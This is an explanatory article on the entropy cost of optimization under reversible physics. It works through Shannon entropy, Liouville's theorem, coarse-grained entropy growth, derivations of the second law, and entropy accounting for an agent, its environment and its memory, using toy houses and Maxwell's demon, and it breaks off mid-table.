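# Thermodynamic limits on optimization: why narrowing one part of the world has an entropy cost

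## States, entropy and the apparent conflict with reversible physics

The thermodynamic limits on optimization are the limits that physics places on steering part of the world into a few chosen states. Such steering lowers that part's entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no answers needed to learn its exact state. But the microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states of the whole world into the same state, so the differences removed from the steered part must persist elsewhere. The subject belongs partly to statistical mechanics and information theory, and partly to agent foundations, the study of what it means for a physical thing to have goals and act on them.

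A builder is a standard example of optimization. The bricks, timber and pipe may start almost anywhere on the site, and a competent builder turns nearly any such arrangement into the planned house. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C pairs this example with a chess player who drives many different mid-game positions toward checkmate. In both cases, someone who knows very little about the start can predict the end, because many starting arrangements lead to few final ones.

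Reversible physics seems to rule that out. A microstate is a complete description of a physical system at one moment, down to the position and velocity of every particle. Reversible dynamics is a law of motion that takes distinct microstates to distinct microstates, so anyone who knew the present microstate and the law could in principle work out the past. Hanson (1992) points out in *Reversible Agents* that if a system has ten possible states now, it has ten at any earlier or later time. The physicist Leonard Susskind holds that the conservation of information underlies every other law and, according to Scientific American's *Will the Universe Remember Us after We're Gone?*, calls it the "minus-first law". Hanson more cautiously describes the known laws as approximately reversible, while the thermodynamic argument treats them as exactly reversible.

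Let X be the set of all microstates of an isolated system containing the site, the builder and the surroundings, and let f map each microstate in X to the one it becomes by the end of the job. Reversibility means that f(x) = f(y) only when x = y. If the job may start in any microstate from a set B, it ends in one from f(B), which has exactly as many members as B. But the builder seems to take a very large set of starting states to a very small set of final states, which no reversible f on a single set of states can do.

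*The ground of optimization*, an essay on how to define optimization physically, imagines a team of builders in a closed chamber with food, beds, a power source, materials and a blueprint. Left alone, the chamber evolves toward configurations that contain a house. This is compatible with reversible physics because "there is a house" specifies only where the bricks are. It leaves open the motion of the air, the charge in the power source and the contents of the builders' memories, so an immense number of the chamber's microstates contain the same house, and each starting microstate can lead to a different final one. Physicists call this kind of description coarse-graining. They divide the microstates into cells and track only which cell the system is in.

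### Small state spaces

Suppose a toy house has three parts, each either in place (1) or not (0). Its state space, the set of all its possible microstates, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members, from 000 to 111. The dynamics is a map on this set, which we can draw as one arrow from each state to the next. If the map is reversible, exactly one arrow also arrives at each state.

*Information definition*, a physics tutorial, describes a system with six states, A to F. A permissible law can take the system through all six in a single loop. It can also have separate loops, in which A, B and F form a cycle, C and E alternate, and D stays unchanged. A law under which two different states lead to C is not permissible, because someone who finds the system in C can't tell which state it came from.

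A deterministic law isn't necessarily reversible. In an example from PBS's *Why quantum information is never destroyed*, A and B both lead to C, so the future is perfectly predictable, but it's impossible to tell from C which state came before it. "Put every part in its place", taken as a law of motion for the toy house alone, has the same problem because it sends all eight states to 111. Computers contain billions of such maps. Hanson points out that an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, takes four possible inputs to two possible outputs.

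*Generalized heat engine* describes a law that does qualify, using a toy world of coins that each show 0 or 1. One permitted move swaps two coins if a third, the control, shows 0. With three coins there are again eight microstates. The move leaves six of them unchanged and exchanges the two in which the control shows 0 and the other coins differ. Applying the move again restores the original state.

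A plain swap of two coins is enough to show how a part can lose its differences while the whole keeps them. Let the first coin be 0 or 1, nobody knows which, and let the second be 0 for certain. After the swap the first coin is 0 whichever way it started. The pair had two possible microstates, 00 and 10, and it still has two, 00 and 01. The first coin went from two possible states to one, and the second went from one to two. Hanson's rule for physical devices has the same form: whoever wants a many-to-few map in one place must pay for it with a few-to-many map in another. His everyday case is a gear that turns against friction, where a simple rotation ends up as any of a great number of vibrations. (For real particles, whose positions and velocities vary continuously, Liouville's theorem puts volumes where the coins have counts.)

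### Entropy, joint entropy and mutual information

Counting is enough when all the possible states are equally likely. Otherwise one needs a probability distribution, which assigns each state a number from 0 to 1 in such a way that the numbers add up to 1. In 1948 Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defined the entropy of a distribution p as

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the states x. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, a word that Shannon credits to J. W. Tukey. H is zero when one state is certain. For n states it is largest when all of them are equally likely, and then it equals log₂ n. A toy house whose eight states are equally likely therefore has 3 bits of entropy, and a house that is certainly finished has none.

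One bit corresponds to a yes-or-no question that splits the probability in half. Suppose four states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Asking about the states in order from most to least likely takes one question half the time, two questions a quarter of the time and three the rest of the time. The average is 1.75 questions, which matches the 1.75 bits given by the formula. *Introduction to abstract entropy*, a primer that grew out of research on optimization, develops the idea from the children's game Guess Who? It also cautions about the everyday use of "bit", because a two-way switch holds a full bit only if it is equally likely to be on or off. If the switch is on 99 per cent of the time, it holds only about 0.08 bits by Shannon's formula.

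Shannon derived the formula from three requirements. H should vary continuously with the probabilities, it should grow with the number of equally likely options, and if a choice is split into two successive choices, the weighted sum of their entropies should equal the original entropy. Together these requirements fix H up to a constant factor, which sets the unit. Shannon thought the real justification for the definitions lay in their implications rather than in this derivation. *Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* rejects the common description of entropy as disorder and interprets it instead as missing information, meaning what a distribution leaves out about the actual state.

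The joint entropy H(A,S) of two systems A and S comes from the same formula, applied to pairs of states. Shannon showed that it is never more than H(A) + H(S), and equals that sum only if the two systems are independent. The shortfall is their mutual information,

I(A;S) = H(A) + H(S) − H(A,S),

the number of bits that they carry about each other. *Precision and cost of feedback cooling* (2025) uses the same expression for a feedback controller and the physical system that it cools.

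We can compute all of these for two coins, A and S. In the first case, someone tosses A and S separately, so the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4. In the second, someone tosses A and then lays S down with the same face up, so 00 and 11 each have probability 1/2 and the other two pairs never occur.

| Quantity | Independent coins | S a copy of A |
|---|---|---|
| H(A) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
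| H(S) | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| H(A,S) | 4 × ¼ × log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| I(A;S) | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit |

Each coin alone is fair in both cases, so examining one coin cannot distinguish them. But in the second case, anyone who has seen A also knows S. The uncertainty remaining about S once A is known, H(A,S) − H(A), is 1 bit for the independent coins and 0 for the copies. The two columns show separate set-ups, not a before and an after. A reversible law acting on the two coins alone cannot turn the first case into the second, because it would have to map four possible microstates onto two.

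### From bits to joules per kelvin

Physicists and chemists usually measure entropy in joules per kelvin. The unit goes back to Rudolf Clausius, who in the nineteenth century defined a change in entropy as heat divided by temperature. The link to bits is the Boltzmann constant k, which relates temperature to energy; since the redefinition of the kelvin that metrologists approved in 2018 it has, according to NIST's *Kelvin*, the exact value 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ J/K. In statistical mechanics a system with n equally likely microstates has entropy k ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. One bit is the case n = 2:

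1 bit = k ln 2 ≈ 9.57 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K.

In *Temperature as Joules per Bit*, Bédard, Berthelette and colleagues (2024) regard k as just a conversion factor, which Max Planck put in front of the logarithm of a count to make the statistical quantity agree with Clausius's entropy. They would rather measure entropy in bits and temperature in joules per bit. In their worked example, a mole of helium at room temperature and atmospheric pressure has an entropy of 126 J/K, or about 13.17 × 10²⁴ bits, which is about 22 bits per atom. The disorder of a building site is tiny by comparison. If ten thousand numbered bricks are each equally likely to lie at any of a billion spots, their arrangement has an entropy of about 300,000 bits, or 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ J/K, which is about as much as 14,000 helium atoms have.

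*Information and Entropy in Physical Systems* treats thermodynamic entropy, the quantity a chemist measures, as the special case of Shannon's entropy for a system in equilibrium with a heat bath. In that case, the probability distribution is the one with the highest entropy for a given average energy. Changing units is therefore not enough to show that the entropy of a distribution is thermodynamic entropy. The positions of bricks in a pile are not in this kind of equilibrium, although each brick may well be in equilibrium with the air around it.

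### Subsystem, agent and environment

Accounting for entropy in the builder's work requires dividing the world into three parts. The subsystem S is what the builder steers, here the materials. The agent A is everything that steers, including memory, so it consists of the builder, the tools, the plan and any notes. The environment E is everything else, such as the ground and the air that the work warms. Daniel C uses the same division.

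Whoever describes the system chooses these boundaries, and the mutual information depends on that choice. If two coins that are copies of each other are counted as separate parts, each has 1 bit of entropy and their mutual information is 1 bit. Counting them as one part leaves no mutual information between parts, but their joint entropy is still 1 bit.

*The ground of optimization* goes further and defines an optimizing system without assuming a split between the part that steers and the part that is steered. A robot and the vase it moves divide easily in this way, but the question of which part of a tree steers its growth toward its full height has no sensible answer. An account of narrowing still needs a split, because it has to compare the entropy of one part with that of the rest. The split also has to be explicit. If a builder fills a notebook with measurements and nobody counts the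 notebook's entropy, entropy will seem to have vanished from the site. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses an explicit accounting boundary that includes the agent's reusable memory and the hardware through which the agent acts.

In these terms, the builder narrows S by taking it from a broad distribution over states to a concentrated one, which lowers H(S). Narrowing is a workable first definition of optimization. *Introduction to abstract entropy* similarly describes optimization as a decrease in entropy, but warns that this phrase hides many subtleties. By this measure, a person who solves a thoroughly scrambled Rubik's Cube removes about 65 bits of entropy, the logarithm of the number of positions the cube can have.

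H depends on how the probability is spread, not on which states receive it. In the toy house, a crew that always leaves all three parts out of place therefore narrows the house from 3 bits to 0, just as a crew that always finishes it does. Other definitions of optimization add a ranking of the states or a resistance to disturbance, but both crews must still move the same amount of entropy elsewhere.

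## Why the entropy of the whole cannot fall

Both crews have to move 3 bits out of the toy house because they cannot destroy entropy under a reversible law. The usual explanation is the second law of thermodynamics, under which the entropy of an isolated system does not fall and normally rises. But reversibility alone implies that the entropy of the whole doesn't change at all if one keeps track of every microstate. The two claims are compatible because they concern different quantities. The entropy of the full distribution over microstates stays constant, while the entropy of a coarse-grained description rises. The constancy can be proved in a few lines of algebra, but the rise depends on assumptions that physicists and philosophers still dispute.

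### Reversible maps leave entropy unchanged

Suppose an isolated system has finitely many microstates. Let μ(x) be the probability of microstate x, and let f be the one-to-one map that takes each microstate to the next. After one step, f(x) has the probability that x had before, so the new distribution μ′ satisfies μ′(f(x)) = μ(x). Every microstate y is f(x) for exactly one x, so a sum over y contains the same terms as a sum over x:

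H(μ′) = −Σ μ′(y) log₂ μ′(y) = −Σ μ′(f(x)) log₂ μ′(f(x)) = −Σ μ(x) log₂ μ(x) = H(μ).

The map only changes which state has which probability, so H stays the same. The four states with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 keep their 1.75 bits in any order. If a map merged the last two, the probabilities would become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy would drop to 1.5 bits. Reversible laws rule out such mergers, so the joint entropy of the building site, the builder and the surroundings is the same at the end of the job as at the start, however good the builder is.

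### Liouville's theorem

For real particles, the proof has to deal with volumes instead of counts. Take one particle with position q and momentum p, and let U(q,p) be its energy, which physicists call the Hamiltonian. Hamilton's equations give its motion:

dq/dt = ∂U/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂U/∂q.

Now consider a small rectangle of possible states, with width Δq and height Δp, and let a short time Δt pass. The left and right sides move at slightly different speeds, which multiplies the width by 1 + aΔt, where a = ∂²U/∂q∂p. The top and bottom also move at different speeds, but the minus sign in the second equation makes the factor for the height 1 − aΔt. The new area is

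ΔqΔp(1 + aΔt)(1 − aΔt) = ΔqΔp(1 − a²Δt²).

The terms in Δt cancel. The rectangle also leans slightly, but this too changes the area only by terms in Δt². The area's rate of change is therefore zero at every moment, so the area stays constant. With more particles, the terms for each pair of position and momentum likewise cancel. *Liouville's Theorem and the Second Law*, a short online exposition, proves the theorem this way.

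For example, a freely moving particle of mass m keeps its momentum p and travels at speed p/m, so the top of the rectangle moves ahead of the bottom. The rectangle becomes a parallelogram with the same base and height, and hence the same area. Each patch keeps both its volume and its probability as it moves, so the continuous version of Shannon's entropy also stays constant. In quantum mechanics, the von Neumann entropy plays the same role and is also constant for an isolated system, as Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) note in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*.

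The theorem applies only to a complete description. Roberts (2023), in *Does thermodynamics have a reversibility problem?*, considers a weight of mass m on a spring with friction, whose acceleration is −(kx + cv)/m for position x, velocity v and positive constants k and c. Under this equation, the area of any region of positions and velocities is multiplied by e^(−ct/m) after time t, and the weight comes to rest in the same place wherever it started. The equation appears to map many states to few because it leaves out the air and the atoms of the spring, which take up the energy.

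### How coarse-grained entropy grows

A reversible map can preserve a region's volume while greatly changing its shape. The baker's map, named for the way a baker works dough, stretches a unit square to twice its width, squashes it to half its height, cuts it down the middle and puts the right half on top of the left. No two points land in the same place, and the area doesn't change.

Suppose a microstate is equally likely to be anywhere in a square of side 1/4, aligned with the quarters of the unit square, and an observer can tell only which cell of a 16 × 16 grid it is in.

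| Step | Shape of the region | Grid cells it enters | Coarse-grained entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | square, 1/4 × 1/4 | 16 | 4 bits |
| 1 | rectangle, 1/2 × 1/8 | 16 | 4 bits |
| 2 | 1 strip, 1 × 1/16 | 16 | 4 bits |
| 3 | 2 strips, 1 × 1/32 | 32 | 5 bits |
| 4 | 4 strips, 1 × 1/64 | 64 | 6 bits |
| 5 | 8 strips, 1 × 1/128 | 128 | 7 bits |
| 6 | 16 strips, 1 × 1/256 | 256 | 8 bits |

The region's total area is 1/16 in every row. From step 3 onward its strips are thinner than a grid cell, so the observer can't tell which part of a cell the strips occupy and has to treat the whole cell as possible. Ebtekar (2021), in *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, gives the general rule. For a grid of spacing ε and starting squares of side δ, entropy can no longer fall after log₂(1/ε) − log₂(1/δ) steps and reaches its maximum after log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/δ), which here are steps 2 and 6. A grid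 twice as fine would delay each by one step.

A gas behaves similarly. Chakraborti, Dhar and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy growth during free expansion of an ideal gas*, simulated ten million non-colliding point particles in a one-dimensional box of length 4. The particles start with thermal velocities in the left half, behind a partition that is then removed. On a plot of position against velocity, they first form a solid block, which shears into ever thinner stripes as the fast particles outrun the slow ones. The team divided this plot into cells and computed an entropy from the number of particles in each. It rose by ln 2 per particle, or one bit, which corresponds to no longer knowing which half of the box a particle is in. The entropy of the full distribution stayed constant.

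The height of the cells, Δv, determined how long the rise took. Two particles that start at the same point with velocities differing by Δv meet again after 2L/Δv, where L is the length of the box. By then the particles from one cell have spread evenly through the box. This takes 16 units of time with cells 0.5 high and 160 with cells 0.05 high. With infinitely fine cells the entropy would never rise. But when the team recorded only the density, momentum and energy in each stretch of the box, the rise was steady and hardly depended on the length of the stretches. In a follow-up with interacting particles, *Boltzmann's entropy during free expansion of an interacting ideal gas* (2022) by Chakraborti, Dhar and Kundu, both ways of coarse-graining gave the same steadily rising curve in the limit of large systems and small cells. The strong dependence on the grid therefore seems specific to gases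 without collisions. The first experiment also shows that entropy can grow without chaos, since its gas wasn't chaotic.

If the distribution starts out even within each cell, coarse-grained entropy cannot fall below its starting value. The coarse-grained and full entropies are equal at the start. The full entropy then stays constant, and ignoring the detail within cells can only add to it. Ebtekar and Hutter object that this type of argument works only once. By the next day the distribution is no longer even within cells, so the argument doesn't show that entropy will rise from that day to the one after.

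### Deriving the second law

Comparing any two times requires a stronger assumption. Daniel C's discussion of optimization follows a derivation by Ebtekar and Hutter. Divide the microstates into cells, and let π(x) be the volume of cell x. Let P(y,x) be the fraction of cell x that the dynamics carries into cell y in one time step. For each x, these fractions add up to 1.

The assumption is that the sequence of cells is a Markov process, meaning that the probability of the next cell depends only on the present one, and that the fractions P(y,x) are the transition probabilities. In effect, this treats the microstate as equally likely to be anywhere in its current cell, regardless of how it got there.

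Reversibility comes in through the volumes. The dynamics creates and destroys no volume, so whatever flows into cell y must fill it exactly:

Σₓ P(y,x) π(x) = π(y).

A set of volumes with this property is called a stationary measure. The rule "Put every part in its place" violates the condition because it sends all eight states of the toy house to 111, which has room for only one state.

We can also ask what share of cell y came from cell x. This is the dual probability

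P̃(x,y) = P(y,x) π(x) / π(y),

and because the volumes are stationary, the shares add up to 1 for each y. They are the actual probabilities of the reverse step only at equilibrium, when the probability of each cell is proportional to its volume.

Now let μ(x) be the probability that the system is in cell x, with none of these probabilities zero. After one step the probabilities are μ′(y) = Σₓ P(y,x) μ(x). Assign to each cell the entropy log₂[π(x)/μ(x)], which is high for cells that are large or improbable. Its average is

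H_π(μ) = Σ μ(x) log₂[π(x)/μ(x)].

If every cell has volume 1, this is Shannon's H. A transition from x to y then produces an amount of entropy

σ = log₂[π(y)/μ′(y)] − log₂[π(x)/μ(x)],

which can be negative. To find out about its average, it helps to average 2^(−σ) first. The transition from x to y has probability μ(x)P(y,x), and 2^(−σ) equals π(x)μ′(y)/[μ(x)π(y)]. When we multiply the two, μ(x) cancels and P̃(x,y)μ′(y) remains. Adding this up over x gives μ′(y), and adding that up over y gives 1. With angle brackets for the average,

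⟨2^(−σ)⟩ = 1.

By Jensen's inequality, the average of an upward-curving function is at least as large as the function of the average. So 1 = ⟨2^(−σ)⟩ ≥ 2^(−⟨σ⟩), which requires ⟨σ⟩ ≥ 0. Since ⟨σ⟩ is H_π(μ′) − H_π(μ), the entropy of the coarse-grained distribution does not fall. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

In a single run σ may still be negative, but the equality ⟨2^(−σ)⟩ = 1 limits how often this happens. A drop of k bits or more has a probability of at most 2^(−k). For a drop of 20 bits, which is only 2 × 10⁻²² J/K, the probability is less than one in a million.

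Daniel C points out that the inequality holds even without stationary volumes if we compare the later probabilities with the volumes that actually arrive in each state. In the toy house, state 111 would then have a volume of 8 and an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits, the same as at the start. Stationarity lets us use the same volumes before and after. The derivation doesn't involve heat or energy, so similar results might hold outside physics. Gyenis (2026) argues in *The Causal Second Law* that, in the special sciences, entropy cannot decrease from a robust cause to its effect under certain assumptions.

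### A two-cell example

Suppose a box has a left cell L and a right cell R of equal volume, and a quarter of each cell's volume moves to the other in each step. A particle starts in L with probability 0.9 and in R with probability 0.1. After one step, the probability that it is in L is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7.

| Transition | Probability | σ in bits | 2^(−σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L to L | 0.675 | 0.36 | 7/9 |
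| L to R | 0.225 | 1.58 | 1/3 |
| R to L | 0.025 | −2.81 | 7 |
| R to R | 0.075 | −1.58 | 3 |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is exactly 1, and that of σ is 0.41 bits. The entropy of the distribution rises by that amount, from 0.47 to 0.88 bits, although one run in ten has a negative σ. The entropy reaches 0.97 bits after a second step and 0.99 after a third, approaching the maximum of 1.

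When cells have unequal volumes, their Shannon entropy H can fall without violating the second law. Suppose R has three times the volume of L, both are equally likely at first, and one step mixes the box completely. The probabilities of L and R go from 1/2 and 1/2 to 1/4 and 3/4, so H falls from 1 bit to 0.81. But R contains more microstates than L, and H_π, which takes the volumes into account, rises from 1.79 bits to 2.

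### When is a coarse-graining Markovian?

This argument depends on the Markov assumption, and Ebtekar and Hutter call it an open problem to characterize which coarse-grainings satisfy it even approximately. The gas without collisions violates it for some grids. Its entropy oscillates slightly on the way to its final value, whereas entropy cannot fall in a Markov process with stationary volumes. A failure that matters more for agents occurs if we describe a computer only by its temperature, pressure and composition, because we then lump together memory states that stay distinct for years and lead to different behaviour. Ebtekar and Hutter therefore give each setting of the memory its own cell. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) finds none of the proposed justifications for coarse-graining entirely satisfactory.

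The assumption holds exactly for some reversible systems. Pierre Gaspard's multibaker map links many baker's maps together and reproduces a random walk. *Diffusive Lorentz gases and multibaker maps are compatible with irreversible thermodynamics* treats it as a simplified version of the Lorentz gas, a mechanical model in which a particle bounces among fixed disks. Altaner and Vollmer generalized the construction to arbitrary Markov chains in *A microscopic perspective on stochastic thermodynamics* (2012).

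A simplified version by Ebtekar and Hutter can reproduce the two-cell box. The full microstate consists of the particle's cell and an endless row of digits, each from 0 to 3. At each step the row shifts by one place and a new digit is read. If that digit is 0, the particle changes cells, and otherwise it stays. The used digit remains in the row. This law is deterministic, and anyone who knows the used digits can run it backwards. For example, if the particle is now in R and the used digits contain a single 0, it must have started in L. The only randomness is in the starting condition, where the digits are independent and each of the four values is equally likely.

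If we ignore the digits, the particle follows exactly the Markov process in the table, but the entropy of the whole system does not change. After three steps the particle's cell and the three used digits have a joint entropy of 6.47 bits, of which 0.47 come from the particle's uncertain start and 6 from the digits. Their separate entropies are now 0.99 and 6 bits, which add up to 0.52 bits more than the joint entropy. This excess is the mutual information between the particle and the used digits, and it equals the rise in the particle's coarse-grained entropy.

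These maps prove that a reversible law can produce irreversible behaviour at a coarser level. They don't show that air or brick behaves this way, because their designers supply endless fresh randomness, which in a gas would have to come from the hidden details of molecular motion.

### Reversal and recurrence

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. If a gas has spread from the left half of its box to fill the whole box, reversing every velocity would make the particles retrace their paths into the left half, and the coarse-grained entropy would fall. Nobody could carry out such a reversal, but the objection doesn't require it. As *The Thermodynamic Arrow* emphasizes, Loschmidt's point was that the reverse motion is just as compatible with the laws.

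The standard reply is that such microstates exist but are extremely rare. In a gas without collisions, the microstates that will have all N particles in the left half at some chosen later time occupy the same volume, by Liouville's theorem, as those that have all the particles there now. That volume is a fraction 2^(−N) of the total, or about one in 10^3,010,300 for ten million particles. Such microstates are also easily disrupted by small disturbances. Chakraborti and colleagues prepared a gas in which neighbouring particles had equal and opposite velocities, so that all of them kept returning to their starting points and the entropy rose and fell forever. When they randomly changed each velocity by at most a tenth, the entropy rose by one bit per particle and stayed there.

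In the multibaker map, the derivation fails under reversal because a reversed run reads digits that the system has already used. These digits are correlated with the particle's position in a way that undoes each move. They are not independent random draws, so the reversed run doesn't have the same Markov transition probabilities.

Ernst Zermelo raised a different objection in 1896, based on a theorem by Henri Poincaré. A system that preserves volume and has only a finite volume available must return arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The proof starts with a small region of states. Its images after successive steps all have the same volume, so they can't fit into a finite space without overlapping. If the images after i and j steps overlap, running both back i steps shows that the region overlaps its own image after j − i steps, so some of its states have returned. Because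 the system must return close to its starting point, entropy that has risen must eventually fall again.

The answer is partly that recurrence takes so long. If a gas of only 100 particles took a new random arrangement every nanosecond, all of them would be in the left half about once every 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the present age of the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a further reply by Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest. In a large collection of systems that all start in the same condition, each system recurs, but the state that most of them are in can still move steadily toward equilibrium. Similarly, the particle in the two-cell box keeps returning to the left cell, while the entropy of its distribution rises toward 1 bit and never falls.

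### The low-entropy past

Counting microstates explains why entropy should rise from today to tomorrow, but it also wrongly implies that entropy was higher yesterday. Nearly all the microstates compatible with a half-expanded gas lead to a more even spread, and nearly all also came from one. The baker's map has the same symmetry. Applied in reverse to the small square, it again gives coarse-grained entropies of 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 bits, so entropy rises in both directions from the special state at step 0.

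Most accounts therefore add the Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that the hidden details must also start out with enough randomness to keep supplying it long afterwards. Ebtekar proved that, for certain extensions of the multibaker map, any smooth starting distribution meets this requirement. After a brief mixing period, the cells follow Markov statistics toward the future and a mirror image of them toward the past. On this picture, the Big Bang would be the moment from which entropy rises in both directions of time.

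Thermodynamics itself doesn't remove the need for such a condition. Strictly, the second law compares only equilibrium states and doesn't guarantee that a system will reach one. Harvey Brown and Jos Uffink proposed a separate law for the spontaneous approach to equilibrium, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*. (They call it the "Minus First Law", not to be confused with Susskind's nearly identical name for the conservation of information.) Even their law allows systems to approach equilibrium in both directions of time. Roberts denies that universal entropy increase is a law of thermodynamics. In his view, the asymmetry comes either from incomplete descriptions, like that of the weight on the spring, or from special initial conditions. Some physicists attribute the arrow of time to decoherence, the effect of environmental noise on a quantum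 system, but Callender (2021) points out in *Notes to Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time* that decoherence also obeys reversible equations and would still need a special initial condition.

Ludwig Boltzmann eventually tried to do without a special beginning. He suggested that the universe as a whole is in equilibrium and our region is a rare fluctuation away from it. Encyclopedia.com's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* outlines this late view. But small fluctuations are far more common than large ones. The present state of a building site would therefore be much more likely to have arisen by chance a moment ago than through a long history, which would require a still larger fluctuation. The builder's notes and memories would then almost certainly describe a past that never happened.

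## The entropy account of subsystem, agent and environment

Outside such thought experiments, a builder's notes usually do match the site, which means the notes and the site have mutual information. Because of such mutual information, the familiar rule that entropy removed from one place must turn up in another is sure to hold in full only if the subsystem, the agent and the environment start out independent of one another.

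### The identity and its bound

The total correlation of the three parts is the amount by which their separate entropies exceed their joint entropy:

C = H(S) + H(A) + H(E) − H(S,A,E).

With only two parts, this is their mutual information. C is never negative, and it is zero only if the parts are independent. Now let the whole evolve reversibly, and write Δ for the value at the end minus the value at the start. The joint entropy doesn't change, so

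ΔH(S) + ΔH(A) + ΔH(E) = ΔC.

If the agent narrows S by d bits, then ΔH(S) = −d, and

ΔH(A) + ΔH(E) = d + ΔC.

C starts at some value C₀ and cannot end below zero, so it can fall by at most C₀. Therefore

ΔH(A) + ΔH(E) ≥ d − C₀.

If the parts start independent, C₀ is zero, so the agent and environment must together gain at least d bits of entropy. They need not gain any if C₀ is at least d.

Riechers and Gu (2020), in *Initial-State Dependence of Thermodynamic Dissipation for any Quantum Process*, derive the same identity for a quantum system and its surroundings, with von Neumann entropy in place of Shannon entropy. Their derivation allows surroundings of any size and any initial correlations. It uses only the definition of total correlation and the fact that the joint entropy stays constant, so it doesn't depend on temperature or equilibrium.

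A coarse-grained description changes the account slightly, because its joint entropy can rise. If it rises by σ bits, the agent and environment gain d + ΔC + σ, so the bound still holds and the true gain is larger. (If the cells have unequal volumes, H_π takes the place of H.)

C can also rise. Suppose the toy house has 3 bits of entropy, and both the crew's memory and a camera on the site start blank. The crew and the camera each record which parts are in place, and the crew then uses its record to finish the house. H(S) falls from 3 bits to 0, while H(A) and H(E) each rise from 0 to 3. The crew and the camera together gain 6 bits, although the house loses only 3. Because the two records are copies of each other, C rises by 3 bits and the joint entropy stays at 3 bits.

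### Expelling entropy into the environment

Daniel C distinguishes three ways an agent can narrow a subsystem without lowering the entropy of the whole. One is to expel entropy into the environment, usually as waste heat, as a refrigerator does. A system with a few dozen states is enough to show how this works.

Let Y be the contents of the refrigerator, with four possible states, and X the air outside, with eight. Together they have 32 joint states. At the start X is certainly in state 1, while Y is equally likely to be in any of its four states. The law of motion includes these four arrows:

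- X1 Y1 → X2 Y1
- X1 Y2 → X4 Y1
- X1 Y3 → X6 Y1
- X1 Y4 → X8 Y1

No two arrows lead to the same joint state, and the remaining 28 starting states can be paired with the remaining 28 final states in any order, so the four arrows fit into a reversible law. The agent is the machinery that carries it out, and its own state is certain before and after.

| Quantity | Before | After, with X tracked exactly | After, with X known only to lie between 2 and 8 |
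|---|---|---|---|
| H(Y), the subsystem | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| H(A), the agent | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| H(X), the environment | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2.81 bits |
| Total correlation | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Joint entropy | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2.81 bits |

Four starting states lead to four final ones, so an observer who follows them exactly finds that 2 bits have moved from Y to X. An observer for whom it is too much work to find which states X can reach might record only that X is from 2 to 8. That leaves seven possibilities, or about 2.81 bits (log₂ 7). The extra 0.81 bits come from the coarser description, as in the baker's map once its strips become thinner than a grid cell.

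The careless observer cannot get those 0.81 bits back by running the process in reverse. The reversed arrows take X2, X4, X6 and X8 back to X1, provided Y is in state 1. These fill all four joint states that contain X1, so X3, X5 and X7 must go to other states. An observer who considers all seven states equally likely can therefore expect X to return to state 1 only four times in seven.

The method works without knowledge of Y, since the same law works for all four of Y's states, but X's entropy must be able to increase. If all 32 joint states started equally likely, they would stay equally likely under any reversible law, and Y would keep its 2 bits. On a real building site, the heat released by the work makes more microstates available to the air and the ground.

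### Absorbing entropy into memory

The entropy can also go into the agent. Daniel C's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary doorkeeper that opens and closes a small door between two halves of a box of gas until all the molecules are on the right. A molecule now on the right may have started there, or the demon may have let it through from the left. The gas looks the same in both cases. Under reversible physics, the two cases must still end in different states, so if nothing else has changed, the difference must be in the demon's memory.

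Ebtekar and Hutter break the process into two reversible steps, which we can apply to the toy house. The crew has three blank memory coins, one for each part. It first copies the state of the house, x, into memory, and then puts in place each part that the memory lists as missing:

(000, x) → (x, x) → (x, 111).

The first entry in each pair is the memory and the second is the house. The environment plays no role and keeps its entropy.

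| Quantity | Before | After copying | After building |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(S), the house | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| H(A), the memory | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| I(A;S) | 0 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| H(A,S) | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

Copying leaves the house's entropy unchanged. It raises the memory's entropy by 3 bits and creates 3 bits of mutual information, so the joint entropy also stays the same. Building then uses up the mutual information. The crew cannot then reset its memory by mapping every (x, 111) to (000, 111), because this would merge eight joint states into one. The crew could clear the house only because the memory held a copy of its state, and there is no other copy that would let the crew clear the memory in the same way.

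The size of the memory limits this method. According to *Use of mutual information to decrease entropy*, Maxwell's demon can lower the entropy of its surroundings by the difference between the maximum entropy of its recording device and the device's initial entropy. The ten thousand bricks discussed earlier have 300,000 bits of entropy, which would fit in a blank file of under 40 kilobytes. But a blank one-terabyte drive could absorb less than a trillionth of the entropy of a mole of helium. The paper therefore concludes that a demon with human-scale recording devices can reduce the entropy of a gas only negligibly.

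### Using up existing knowledge

In the table for the toy house, only the last step narrows anything, and no other entropy rises during that step. An agent that already has the information can start at that step. Daniel C counts this as a separate way to optimize, in which the agent uses its mutual information with the subsystem to erase the subsystem's copy.

For a second small example, let M be the memory of a well-informed demon and Y the subsystem, with four states each. At the start M always matches Y, and the four matching pairs are equally likely. The demon then moves Y to state 1 and leaves its memory as it is. With the state of M written first and that of Y second, this gives one arrow for each m from 1 to 4:

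(m, m) → (m, 1).

| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
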